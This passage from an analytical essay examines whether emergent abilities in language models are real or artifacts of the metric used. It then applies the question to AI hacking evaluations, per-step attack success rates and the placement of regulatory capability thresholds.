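In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the 32-step attack. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right 60% of the time, it gets the whole answer right only 8% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. They acknowledge that digits aren't really independent either. When they scored GPT-3's answers by roughly how many digits were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also tested the smaller models on more questions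 and found that these models were already doing slightly better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on it appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer's team also produced new "emergent abilities" in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

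A pass mark has the same effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model's underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of its size, but the test records only whether the score is above the mark. The reported ability jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size. Moving the pass mark would move the jump, so this threshold fails the natural-kind test, as the 10^25 line does.

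But some jumps remain even when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored multiple-choice tests using the probability a model assigned to the right answer, which can rise smoothly. Performance still began to rise sharply only after the model's average error at predicting text had fallen below a certain level.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that each side was partly right. They trained hundreds of small models of various sizes to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than those used in training. Models of the same size differed only in the random choices made at the start of training. At many sizes, some models had learned to add the longer numbers and others hadn't, with few in between. The share that had learned rose gradually with model size.

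A developer who trained a single model at each size would therefore see a sudden jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous metric, so the scoring hadn't created them. There also seemed to be a real minimum size for learning the skill, but it was well below the size at which most models learned it.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) suggests how sudden jumps might arise inside a model. It followed small language models through training, using ten random starts for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random moments, when a model learned which parts of a text it needed to connect for a particular task. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.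 It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

The evidence for random jumps comes mostly from small models, because training hundreds of copies of a leading model would be far too expensive. People also use the word "emergent" in more than one way. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers apply it to any ability that developers didn't explicitly train a model to have. Such an ability could still improve gradually.

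### A jump in the score or a jump in the harm

Some jumps in a test score have no important consequences. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with some multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored close to zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The difference arose mainly because the higher-scoring copies had learned to answer in the required format, which doesn't make a model any more dangerous.

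Consequences can also change abruptly while a fair measure of capability changes gradually. If a model gets four digits of a five-digit sum right, partial credit is reasonable, because its answer may be close to the truth. But a five-digit combination with only four correct digits doesn't open a lock, so all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate there. Per-digit accuracy would still be worth measuring, because it could show that the model was about to start opening locks.

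The simulated network attack falls between the sum and the lock. An attacker who wants to take over the whole network needs every step, but one who wants to steal customer records might get them halfway through. A skilled attacker might also do the one step the model can't. We may learn more about these attackers from the average number of steps the model completes than from the number of attacks it finishes.

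Epoch AI reports that some people think the fears about Mythos are exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a disaster as soon as a model passed a certain score. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that can finish them may still fail against a well-protected company. But the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the models are harmless, because safeguards may have prevented one or attackers may need more time.

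### Finding the threshold in time

Even a real threshold may be impossible to locate before someone crosses it. Suppose that the feedback in AI research is either 0.99 or 1.01. After ten rounds, the total improvement would be 9.6 or 10.5 units, which would be hard to tell apart. After 1,000 rounds, it would be about 100 or 2.1 million units. Cunningham and colleagues are far from being able to measure the feedback to within 1%. AISI similarly says that we can't tell from its evidence on hacking when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

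The threshold can also move. If a company's defences reduced a model's success rate per step from 99% to 95%, its chance of completing a 32-step attack would fall from 73% to 19%. Attackers can offset this by trying more often. At 90% per step, a single attempt succeeds only 3% of the time, but 100 independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. The same model could therefore be dangerous if anyone can run it cheaply, but much less so if its developer limits who can use it and watches for repeated attacks.

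Limiting access to a capability may only delay its spread, however. In July 2026, AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, was only four to seven months behind the best models at hacking.

A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, which doesn't depend on how many attempts an attacker later makes, how much computation each attempt uses or how good the victim's defences are. Two models trained with the same compute could be on opposite sides of a real threshold because their developers released them differently, or because one training run happened to turn out better.

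Even lawmakers who knew where a real threshold was would have reason to set the legal limit below it, just as a company might leave a margin below a capability threshold. Someone who fears self-sustaining acceleration should therefore want safeguards to begin while the feedback is still below 1. The threshold is at 1, but that doesn't determine whether safeguards should start at 0.7 or 0.8.
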